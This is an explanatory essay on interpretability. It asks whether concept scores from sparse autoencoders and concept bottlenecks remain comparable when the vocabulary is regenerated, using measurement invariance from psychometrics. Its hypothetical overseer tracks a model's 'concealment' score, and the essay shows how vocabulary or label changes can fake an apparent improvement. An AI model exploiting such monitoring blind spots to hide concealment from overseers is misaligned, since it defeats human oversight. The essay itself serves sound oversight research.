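# Are Concept-Based Explanations Comparable When the Concept Vocabulary Is Regenerated?

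## Concept-based explanations and how their vocabularies are regenerated

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network is doing in terms of properties that a person can name, such as "striped" for a picture or "refusal" or "concealing information" for a conversation. Networks do not come with such terms. A network turns its input, layer by layer, into long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and computes its output from the last list. The activations contain whatever information the network has extracted from the input, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals little.

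Concept-based methods get around this by tying the activations to a set of named concepts, the concept vocabulary. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) use "concept" for a description, in terms people can understand, of some regularity or attribute that the model picked up in training. Each concept gets a concept score on each input, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the model's processing of that input or how much it matters to that processing.

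Such scores appeal to anyone overseeing a model through a series of updates. Each update produces a new model version, with its own fixed set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers already compare versions routinely. For example, *System Card* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's safety and capability report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compares behaviour and reports that the new model is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Claude Mythos 5. Concept scores promise a comparison of the models' internal processing, which could matter a good deal if a model's behaviour under testing were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

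Developers often regenerate the vocabulary, meaning they produce it afresh, when the model changes. A changed score may then reflect a changed model or a changed list of concepts. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and questionnaires, face a similar problem when two groups of people answer what is supposed to be the same questionnaire, and they have developed methods for checking when the groups' scores are comparable. How much those methods help here depends on where concept vocabularies come from.

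### Concepts that people choose

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. Using the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, which separates the striped set's activations from the random set's with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector for "striped" is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Some of the experiments used only about 30 pictures from a search engine.

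The score comes from a small push. If *f(x)* is the list of activations for a picture *x*, *g* is the network's output for "zebra" and *v* is the concept vector, then the sensitivity of the prediction to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla g(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the zebra output rises as the activations move along *v*. Kim and colleagues then took the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. One weakness is obvious enough: any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector. So they refitted the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept the concept only if its share differed reliably from one half.

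The same idea works on text. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic computed directions for emotion concepts from the model's activations on synthetic stories whose characters experience a specified emotion. It then compared the readings across several Claude models. On questions about the model's own circumstances, most models' readings were close to those for prompts in which a user expresses distress, while Mythos Preview's were clearly less sad. An overseer would like to make this kind of comparison between versions, but a direction in one model's activations does not automatically have a meaning in another's.

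The choice of examples matters a great deal, according to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues. They computed vectors for 32 concepts in a single scene-classification network twice, using two collections of labelled images. Each set of vectors identified its concepts well within its own collection, but the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". In a separate test, they used the two collections to name 123 individual units of the same network, and 60 of the units got very different names. One was "pool-table" according to the first collection and "horse" according to the second.

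People choose the concepts in this method, but they don't have to supply the images. Because collecting images is slow, *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators could supply them instead, using 41 concepts, three generators and 200 synthetic images per concept from each generator. In such a pipeline, changing the generator changes the examples behind every vector, even if the concept names stay the same.

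### Concepts that a language model writes

A concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the network. An extractor turns the input into a list of concept scores, and a simple layer, typically linear, computes the prediction from those scores (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*). The layer uses only these scores, so anyone can see which concepts contributed to the prediction.

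Early concept bottleneck models needed experts to choose the concepts and label the data. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts. The researchers asked it for the most important features for recognising each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers included a wet suit and flippers. Filters then removed concepts that were too long, too close to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scored every remaining concept on every training image, and the researchers trained a new layer on top of the existing network to follow those scores. A final layer, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, predicted the class. In the finished model, "citrus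 fruit" counts towards both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours favour "orange" and yellow colours favour "lemon".

Since GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, Oikarinen and colleagues also regenerated the concept list for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained the model. The new list had 4,380 concepts, compared with 4,523 originally. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 71.89% compared with an average of 71.95% originally, but the explanations changed more. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important under both lists but contributed different amounts, and the concepts used and their weights could otherwise be quite different. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence of a stable vocabulary, because a model can be equally accurate with a regenerated vocabulary and still explain the same decision differently.

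Language models can also do the scoring. The procedure in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) drops one concept at a time, asks a language model for replacements, has the language model answer each candidate question for every case, and decides statistically whether to accept the swap. The paper's example of predicting hospital readmission shows why concept lists drift. "Smoking status" has many close alternatives, including whether the patient has quit smoking and the broader "substance use". All are sensible concepts, but a patient who quit last year might well score differently on each. Feng and colleagues warn that a language model may also be inconsistent in the concepts it proposes.

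### Features that a sparse autoencoder finds

With the third method nobody names a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions out of many. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, a list of *D* numbers. The SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *z* has *K* entries, with *K* usually much larger than *D*. Training adjusts the two matrices *W* and the two offsets *b* to make this quantity small, on average over many inputs:

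$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} |z_k|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of *h*. The second penalises activity in *z*, which pushes most of its entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Column *k* of *W<sub>d</sub>* is a direction in the model's activations, and *z<sub>k</sub>* is how strongly the input activates it. A direction together with its activation strength is called a feature, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. The natural concept score here is *z<sub>k</sub>*.

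Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied a close variant of these equations to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Many variants now exist, and several drop the penalty and control the number of active features directly, for instance by keeping only a fixed number per input.

The features have no names until another language model labels them. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of text on which a feature was active and had it write a description. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations was the label's score. Among the first five features from one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed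 by a subject or object" scored −0.11, no better than no label at all. Labels can also be too broad. One feature was active almost entirely on apostrophes, but two others were active on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't" instead, and a hasty labeller might call all three "apostrophes".

Distinguishing a feature from its label is therefore useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature's description as "a hypothesis about its behavior", to be tested on cases where the feature should be active and on near misses where it shouldn't. They also point out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular concept. A dictionary may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a broader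 one, so an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing from the model.

Despite this, SAEs are used in practical oversight. In February 2026 Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate behaviour in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its card for Mythos Preview, two months later, is more relevant to concealment. Features with labels such as "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" became active in a response about not wanting to perform emotions that one does not feel. Anthropic rightly cautioned that the activations did not obviously indicate anything beyond the literal content of the text. A feature labelled "hiding" may respond to talk about hiding, and a score built from it would then measure the topic of conversation.

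*Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines these methods. It uses an SAE to find features in an image model and a multimodal language model to name them from the images that activate them most. The named features then serve as a bottleneck for prediction.

### What regeneration changes

Regeneration can replace the dictionary, the list of names, the labels on the features, the model that assigns the scores, or several of these at once. A model update tends to force at least one of these changes, though the reasons vary.

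The dictionary is the vocabulary most closely tied to the model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard procedure: engineers hold the model's weights fixed and train the SAE on the activations those weights produce. Changing the weights changes the activations for the same input, so the old directions may no longer fit. According to *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), existing SAE methods remain specific to one model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the methods in the Mythos Preview card, describes an even narrower case, an SAE trained on a single snapshot from the later stages of that model's training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Retraining also changes the dictionary for reasons besides the new weights, since a second training run on the same model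 recovers only some of the first run's features.

An overseer could keep the names fixed by scoring new versions with the old dictionary instead of retraining it. But that dictionary's directions were fitted to old activations, and it has no room for new concepts. A label like "rootkit/backdoor", which the digest gives as an example from Mythos Preview, would have been of little use for a model that only held conversations. New abilities bring new ways to misbehave, and the list of names has to grow to cover them. In a bottleneck model, even adding a name disturbs the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues note that new concepts require retraining both the layer that produces the concept scores and the layer that turns them into a prediction.

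Labels also go out of date because the labelling models do. The studies in Feldhus and Kopf's survey used GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini models, among others. Feldhus and Kopf describe the resulting labels as highly sensitive to the prompt and to the choice of labelling model. Relabelling leaves every activation unchanged, but it changes which features an overseer finds when searching the dictionary for "concealment". The models used to generate written vocabularies change too. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of Oikarinen and colleagues' 2023 prompts word for word, but sends them to GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.

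The scoring model can also change, which is easy to overlook because the concept names stay the same. Some of the bottleneck methods that Debole and colleagues compared score a concept by CLIP's similarity between image and text, while others ask a model a yes-or-no question about whether the concept is present. Averaging similarities gives a different quantity from averaging yes-or-no answers, even for a concept as plain as "red". Debole and colleagues also found that, depending on the task, the models' scores could differ considerably from experts' annotations of the same concepts.

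### A concealment score that falls

Suppose, in a hypothetical case with invented numbers, that an overseer wants to know whether a language model is becoming more or less inclined to conceal information from its users. The overseer picks four concepts from an SAE vocabulary ("withholding information", "false reassurance", "avoiding suspicion" and "covering tracks"), runs the model on a fixed set of inputs, and averages the four concept scores over the set. Version A of the model scores 0.30.

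The developer then releases version B, trains a new SAE on its activations, and uses a newer language model to write the labels. The overseer finds the four concepts in the regenerated vocabulary, runs version B on the same inputs, and gets a score of 0.24. This is a fifth lower than before, which raises the question of whether the model has become less inclined to conceal.

It may have. Perhaps the developer trained against exactly this tendency, and the scores fell because there is less of it to detect.

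But the change in vocabulary alone could produce the same drop. Suppose the old dictionary had one feature for withholding information, which scored 0.40, and the new dictionary has two in its place, one for omitting facts and one for answering vaguely. Only the feature for omitting facts has the label the overseer is looking for, and it scores 0.16. If the other three concepts' scores stay the same, the mean drops by 0.24 divided by 4, or 0.06, which is the entire difference.

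Alternatively, the labeller could be responsible. The new labelling model might attach "avoiding suspicion" to a neighbouring feature that is active less often, and give the original feature a blander name, such as "discretion". The overseer would then stop counting the original feature, even though it was still in the dictionary and as active as before.

These causes can also reinforce or offset each other. Version B might conceal more than version A, enough to raise the mean by 0.05 under the old vocabulary, while the new vocabulary and its labels lower it by 0.11. The overseer would still see the mean fall from 0.30 to 0.24, and might report an improvement. The inputs were the same both times, so they cannot explain the drop, but the two means are not enough to distinguish among the remaining causes. To do that, the overseer would need an account of how each of the four scores depends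 on the tendency to conceal, in both version A and version B.

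## What it means to measure the same construct twice

Nobody can directly observe a model's tendency to conceal information. An overseer has to infer it from scores that the tendency is supposed to affect, much as a psychologist infers how extraverted someone is from their answers to questions. Psychometricians call a property inferred this way a construct. Each indicator of it, typically one question on a questionnaire, is an item, and the people who answer are respondents.

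When two groups answer an item differently, they may differ on the construct, or the item may work differently in each group. *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) begins with an example, the scores of 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, on 12 cognitive tests. Three underlying abilities explained most of the pattern in the scores, but not the sex differences on a few tests. One of these was a test of general information, and Meredith thought the difference was almost surely due to these men having had more education than these women. Anyone who used that test alone to compare the groups' ability would also have been measuring their schooling.

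### Equal levels should give equal scores

Meredith's definition of measurement invariance, which he credits to a 1989 paper by G. J. Mellenbergh, rules this out. Let *x* be a set of item scores, *w* the respondent's level of the construct and *v* the respondent's group. The items are measurement invariant if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

for all possible *x*, *w* and *v*, where *F* gives the probability that the scores come out no higher than *x*. In other words, for someone who already knows a respondent's level of the construct, the respondent's group carries no further information about the scores.

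Invariance makes groups' scores comparable but does not require them to be equal, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. If version B of a model conceals much less than version A, its scores on concealment concepts should be lower. Invariance requires only that responses with the same degree of concealment have the same distribution of scores in both versions.

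Invariance also depends on how the respondents are divided. Meredith notes that items can be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is divided by age. By the same reasoning, concepts that behave alike in two model versions over a whole test set might still behave differently on its coding tasks.

Nobody can test the definition directly, because it depends on a level of the construct that nobody observes. Researchers usually assume a model of how the scores depend on the construct and then check whether the same model fits every group (Sterner, 2025, *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*).

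### An intercept, a loading and an error

The usual model is a straight line. For one item and one respondent,

$$y = \nu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon,$$

where *y* is the item's score and *η* is the respondent's level of the construct. The intercept *ν* is the score to expect when the construct is at zero. The loading *λ* is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The error *ε* covers everything else that moves this particular item.

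Suppose the concept "withholding information" has an intercept of 0.10 and a loading of 0.15. A response whose tendency to conceal is 2 then has an expected score of 0.10 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.40. The actual score might be higher because the input quotes a confidentiality clause, and the excess counts as error. The 2 has no meaning on its own because concealment has no natural unit or zero. Analysts have to choose both, for instance by fixing one item's loading at 1 and one group's average level at 0.

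The standard model also assumes that errors are independent of the construct and uncorrelated between items. Two concealment concepts should therefore rise and fall together only because both depend on concealment. To estimate the model, analysts usually also assume that the errors are normally distributed.

Averaging the equation over all the respondents in a group *g* removes the error, which averages zero:

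$$\mu_g = \nu_g + \lambda_g \alpha_g,$$

where *α* is the group's average level of the construct. The overseer in the earlier example saw the average of four such means fall from 0.30 to 0.24. A fall could come from the intercepts, the loadings or *α*, but only *α* concerns how much the model conceals.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians therefore test invariance in steps, holding more of the model equal across the groups at each step. Leitgöb and colleagues describe which comparisons each level of invariance is usually said to permit, although some researchers dispute that comparisons need invariance at all.

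| Level | What is equal in both groups | Comparison permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | None |
| Metric, or weak | The above, and the loadings | Associations between the construct and other variables |
| Scalar, or strong | The above, and the intercepts | Associations and average levels |
| Strict | The above, and the variance of the errors | Associations and average levels |

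Under metric invariance, loadings are equal, so a one-unit difference in the construct produces the same difference in scores in both groups. An overseer could then ask whether concealment rises more steeply with task length in version B than in version A. The overseer still couldn't compare average levels of concealment, because the intercepts may differ, and a higher intercept adds the same amount to every score in a group regardless of the respondents' actual levels.

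Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Leitgöb and colleagues say that it has no direct consequences for comparing averages, and most applied studies skip it. Meredith considered it necessary for fairness because he was thinking about selecting employees and students. If the errors are larger in one group, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of passing a cut-off, even if their expected scores are the same. Oversight involves both comparing averages and applying cut-offs to individual cases. An overseer who compares average concealment between versions needs scalar invariance, but if the overseer flags every response scoring above 0.8, a noisier concept will produce a different number of false alarms.

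Full invariance is rare in survey data. Many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which at least two items have equal loadings and intercepts and the others may differ. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient and a later simulation study that found it sufficient under various conditions.

### How analysts decide

Each step adds constraints to the previous model. These can only worsen the fit, so researchers test whether it worsens by more than expected by chance.

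With two versions and four concepts, each version supplies four means, four variances and six covariances, for a total of 28 observed quantities. The configural model uses 24 parameters to reproduce them, which leaves 4 degrees of freedom, the number of ways the model could turn out wrong. Metric invariance adds three constraints, because one of the four loadings already sets the unit. Scalar invariance adds a net three, because it makes four pairs of intercepts equal but requires the model to estimate the difference in average concealment. Four concepts is close to the minimum, because with three, a model with a single construct can reproduce the covariances exactly, which makes the configural test nearly worthless.

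The chi-square statistic measures how far a model's predictions are from the data. If the added constraints are true, chi-square should rise by roughly the number of constraints. In large samples, though, even a trivial difference between the groups produces a statistically significant rise. Researchers therefore also look at two indices that are less sensitive to sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which all the items are unrelated, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and equals 0 for a perfect fit.

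In a 2002 simulation with two groups, Cheung and Rensvold examined 20 fit indices and recommended the change in CFI as one of three measures that did not depend on sample size or model complexity. The usual rule, which Sterner traces to them and to a 2007 paper by Chen, is that a 0.01 fall in CFI or a 0.01 rise in RMSEA counts against invariance. For comparisons of more than ten groups, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed looser limits in 2014, particularly for loadings, where they allowed a change of 0.02 in CFI and 0.03 in RMSEA. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy found that a stricter CFI limit of 0.002 worked well on simulated data that they knew were not invariant.

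The choice of criterion can decide the result. *A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare* compared professional groups in a study of leadership and job satisfaction in Italy. Requiring equal loadings across the groups raised chi-square by 45.58 (from 1191.47 to 1237.05) for 18 constraints. If the loadings were equal, an increase that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Requiring equal intercepts added a further 106.52 for another 18 constraints. Both steps fail the chi-square test, but CFI fell by only 0.003 and then 0.009, and the study accepted both. Under Meade and colleagues' limit of 0.002, both would have failed.

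Even a fixed limit leaves room for judgement. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* accepted scalar invariance although the CFI fell by 0.011 at the scalar step, just past the limit of 0.010, because the other indices looked good. Sterner advises against taking any cut-off at face value, since the right one depends on sample size, model complexity and the size of the loadings. That is sensible, but it also makes it easier to reach the answer one hoped for, so an overseer would be wise to choose the criteria before seeing the scores. The chi-square test would help little with concept scores, because it is easy to run another hundred thousand inputs, and with enough of them almost any difference is significant. The limits for CFI and RMSEA come from simulations of conventional test data, and nobody has shown that they suit concept scores, which look quite different.

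Psychologists test for measurement invariance inconsistently. Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed how researchers conduct and report 269 of these tests in 126 articles, but the sample included only studies in which researchers had tested for invariance. A broader review of 426 psychology articles with open data, *The dire disregard of measurement invariance testing in psychological science* (2025), found that researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of 929 comparisons. The reviewers then ran 174 new tests on the data. Scalar invariance held in 26% of them, and invariance failed completely in 58%.

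Reporting is also a problem. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* recalculated the degrees of freedom for 302 testing procedures from 128 studies and found at least one discrepancy in about a quarter of the articles. A discrepancy can mean that the researchers fitted a different model from the one they described. If scales that psychologists routinely use fail this often, an overseer should expect a newly trained dictionary to fail often too.

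### Concepts as items

Applying these ideas to concept-based explanations is a proposal, and it first requires deciding what corresponds to the item, the group and the respondent.

Concepts make natural test items. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a function that turns a model's activations into a single number, which covers both concept activation vectors and SAE features. Li and colleagues also borrowed from psychometrics, but to test the reliability and validity of measures that grade explanations. They discarded four of these measures as unreliable. They did not test whether a concept's score means the same thing in two models.

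Each group is a model version together with its vocabulary. In a survey, both groups normally answer the same questions, but after regeneration each model version has been used only with its own vocabulary, so the model and the vocabulary change together. A test of invariance can therefore show that the scores are not comparable, but it can't show whether the new weights or the new vocabulary caused this. The test also requires a way to decide which new concept corresponds to which old one, a problem that doesn't arise with a printed questionnaire.

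The respondent is harder to identify. The amount of concealment can differ between versions even when the overseer runs the same inputs through both, so an input can't be treated as a respondent who takes the test twice. Suppose an input asks the model to summarise an audit of its own earlier work, and the audit found a serious error. Version A leaves the error out of the summary and version B reports it. A good measure of concealment should give version B a lower score.

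The equation shows what goes wrong if the overseer assumes otherwise. For one concept and one input, the expected change in score is

$$E(y_B) - E(y_A) = (\nu_B - \nu_A) + \lambda_B\eta_B - \lambda_A\eta_A.$$

If the intercept and loading have stayed the same, this reduces to *λ*(*η<sub>B</sub>* − *η<sub>A</sub>*), which is the real change in concealment multiplied by the loading. An overseer who assumes that the same input means the same level of concealment sets *η<sub>A</sub>* equal to *η<sub>B</sub>*, so the real change will look like a shift in the intercept or the loading, that is, a fault in the concept. Correcting this supposed fault would then erase a real improvement.

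So the respondent has to be a model version processing an input. Version A summarising the audit and version B summarising it are two respondents, just as a pupil before and after a course counts as two cases when the question is what the pupil has learned. Most of the properties that interest an overseer depend partly on the model, but for some constructs the input alone determines the level, or almost determines it. For example, whether a text is in French does not depend on which version processes it.

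Some studies of language models treat a whole model as one respondent. Comparing two versions this way would leave only two respondents, too few to estimate loadings. Treating each processed input as a respondent gives thousands, but the loadings then describe how concept scores move together across inputs within a version, and are not evidence of how the scores would move together across a long series of versions.

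### Where the analogy strains

Questionnaire answers are usually spread over a scale, but SAE training pushes most concept scores to zero, so a straight line describes them badly. Suppose that in both versions a concept scores zero until concealment reaches 1, then rises by one point for each further point of concealment. If concealment is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each version, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the share of responses above the threshold. The slope is then 0.16 in version A, where average concealment is 0, and 0.50 in version B, where it is 1. The loading appears to have tripled, although the same rule relates concealment to the score in both versions.

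One remedy is to record only whether each concept is active. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics originally developed for test questions with right and wrong answers, models the probability of a "yes" as an S-shaped curve instead of a line. Meredith derived such a curve from the linear model. If an item counts as "yes" whenever its underlying score reaches a threshold *c*, and the errors are normal with variance *θ*, then

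$$P(\text{yes} \mid \eta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu + \lambda\eta - c}{\sqrt{\theta}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable, so the method is well established for invariance.

Recording only whether a concept is active throws away how strongly it was active. It also makes strict invariance necessary again, because the curve now depends on *θ*. A noisier concept has a flatter curve, which looks the same as a smaller loading. Meredith states that the same curves hold in every group only if the underlying scores are strictly invariant. Using the number that enters the ReLU would avoid the zeros, since it is available for every input, but its negative values may mean very little because training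 doesn't reward the SAE for how far below zero they fall.

The choice of inputs causes a different problem. Psychometricians treat respondents as drawn from some population, whereas developers write test prompts, collect them from past incidents or generate them in batches. A comparison then holds for those prompts but perhaps not for ordinary use. Worse, an overseer may pick inputs because the concealment concepts were highly active on them in version A. Meredith proved that selecting respondents on their item scores is incompatible with strong invariance. The reason is regression to the mean. Inputs that scored high in version A did so partly because of positive errors, which needn't recur in version B, so the scores would tend to fall even if the model had not changed. Choosing inputs before looking at any scores avoids this.

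Inputs also come in families, as when a developer writes 50 prompts and makes 20 variants of each. If scores within a family correlate at 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be for independent inputs, so the 1,000 inputs estimate the average about as precisely as 150 independent ones would. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating the family as the unit. The two versions' results on the same input are also related, and the statistical model should allow for that, as models for repeated surveys of the same people do.

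The assumption that errors are uncorrelated is probably the least realistic. In SAEs that fix the number of active features per input, "false reassurance" may be inactive because "withholding information" is active, and the activity penalty in other SAEs has a similar effect. Among responses with the same degree of concealment, one concept's score would then tend to be high when another's is low. An analyst who ignored this could underestimate the loadings or find two constructs where there is one.

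If a dictionary splits one concept across several features, the analyst can add up their activations and treat the total as a single item, which removes the competition within the group. This grouping would also have helped the overseer whose new dictionary had separate features for omitting facts and answering vaguely. But the total hides any shift between features in the group, and an analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the scores can make many differences disappear.

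Errors can also correlate positively. Meredith argued that item bias probably depends on constructs irrelevant to the test's purpose, on which the groups happen to differ. For concealment concepts, an obvious candidate is the topic of conversation. If version B discusses its confidentiality rules more openly than version A, features that respond to talk of secrecy will be more active, and all of the overseer's concept scores may rise together even though the model has become more candid. A test of invariance might not detect this, because when every item shifts in proportion to its loading, the measurement model still fits well and attributes the whole shift to the construct.

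### Human personality tests given to language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models, mainly to ask whether a human personality test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it doesn't. They start from Meredith's definition and the same linear model, treat people as one group and language models as the other, and report that the loadings differ.

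Average scores can look human even when a model's answers contain no information about personality. Personality questionnaires reverse the scoring of some questions, so agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" move the score in opposite directions. A model that gives the same answer to every question can therefore score near the middle of the scale. Human averages are often near the middle too, between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale in one reference sample.

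Other studies found failures at the configural level. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier work showing that language models tend to agree with statements whatever their content, and that their answers don't fall into the groups of questions that define the five human traits. The fit to these groups was poor even where the answers were highly consistent.

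Contreras then built a questionnaire from behaviours specific to language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave it to 25 models 30 times each. Because repeated runs of one model are not independent, Contreras weighted them so that each model counted once. Five factors emerged, and they were very similar in the two halves of the runs, with a congruence of at least 0.957. But the confirmatory factor models fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.646 for the more flexible one and 0.528 for the strict one. A small change in CFI between two constrained models is not very informative when neither fits the data well.

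Congruence can't test metric invariance because it is the cosine between two lists of loadings, so it stays at 1 even if every loading in one list is double its counterpart in the other. The questionnaire's consistency also didn't make it valid, since the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

These results show that a score can be stable, plausible and easy to name without measuring the same thing in a new group. It does not follow that concept scores will fail between two versions of the same model, because people and language models differ far more than successive versions usually do, and the results come from questionnaire answers rather than activations.

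### What researchers have tested for SAE features

There is little evidence either way for SAE features. Mechanistic Validity, a framework for judging claims about how models work internally, lists invariance as one of its six measurement criteria. Its specification, *Measurement Validity* (last updated in May 2026), requires that scores be comparable across model sizes within a family, or that any difference be attributable to the model rather than the instrument. To pass, scores on matched circuits (parts of two networks that do the same job) must differ by no more than the typical variation between random seeds.

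Unlike Meredith's condition, this pass condition compares scores without first matching the models on the construct. A version that conceals less could therefore fail, and one that conceals more could pass if a change in the instrument cancelled the increase.

The framework's *Case Study* of SAE features marks invariance "Not tested". It also notes that researchers typically choose the activation level at which a feature counts as "on" after seeing the data, which would weaken any analysis that records only whether concepts are active. Contreras's more recent study, from June 2026, is about questionnaire answers, and no published study appears to have tested regenerated concept vocabularies at each level of invariance, from configural to strict.

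The *Case Study* rates reliability as weak because retrained dictionaries overlap little. If two dictionaries for the same weights would already fail a test of invariance between model versions, a failure after an update is not evidence that the update changed anything.

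## How much of a vocabulary returns when the model has not changed

A developer who trains two SAEs on the same model version will usually get two different vocabularies. If an overseer's scores then differ, the difference must come from the vocabularies, because the model is the same. This is a question of reliability, which in psychometrics means how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions. Invariance concerns comparisons between model versions.

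The linear model shows why reliability comes first. When one version processes one input, the construct has a single level *η*, however many vocabularies the developer produces. For one concept under vocabularies 1 and 2, the expected change in score is

$$E(y_2) - E(y_1) = (\nu_2 - \nu_1) + (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\eta.$$

This equation has no term for a real change in the model. Regenerating the vocabulary twice on one version therefore shows how far a score can move when the model has not changed, and a difference between versions means little unless it is larger than that.

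In the earlier example, the concealment score fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Suppose the overseer trains four more dictionaries on version A, and the five scores are 0.30, 0.26, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.31 (also invented). Their standard deviation is 0.027, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.027 × √2 = 0.038. A fall of 0.06 is only 1.6 times that, so chance could easily produce it. If the overseer also trains five dictionaries on version B, and their scores are equally scattered, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.017. A fall of 0.06 in the average would be hard to attribute to chance.

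Averaging doesn't remove the effect of anything that all of version B's dictionaries share, such as a newer labelling model. To measure that effect, the overseer could relabel version A's dictionaries with the newer model and see how much the scores change. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a standard set of SAE benchmarks, checking them against the noise that comes from retraining with a new random seed.

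### Matching one dictionary to another

Most studies of regeneration measure how many features come back, which is simpler than a composite score. Researchers first have to work out which new features correspond to which old ones, because two dictionaries could contain identical features in different orders.

Researchers usually scale each feature's direction (a column of *W<sub>d</sub>*) to length 1 and compute the decoder cosine between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. Best-match pairing then matches each old feature to the new feature with which it has the highest cosine, so several old features may share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.

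The two rules can disagree. Suppose "withholding information" has a cosine of 0.90 with new feature P and 0.60 with new feature Q, while "vague answers" has 0.80 with P and 0.10 with Q. Best match pairs both old features with P. One-to-one matching can use P only once, and it pairs P with "vague answers" because that gives the higher total cosine (0.60 + 0.80 rather than 0.90 + 0.10). "Withholding information" is then matched with Q at 0.60, even though its cosine with P is 0.90.

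This seems to be rare in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found essentially the same share of recurring features under both rules. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that 97.8% of the features that matched under either rule matched under both.

Researchers count a feature as recurring if its cosine with its matched partner reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, which is much closer than chance would produce, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that the average absolute cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions is only about 0.035. Paulo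 and Belrose found that the cosines of matched pairs formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches, which they called orphans.

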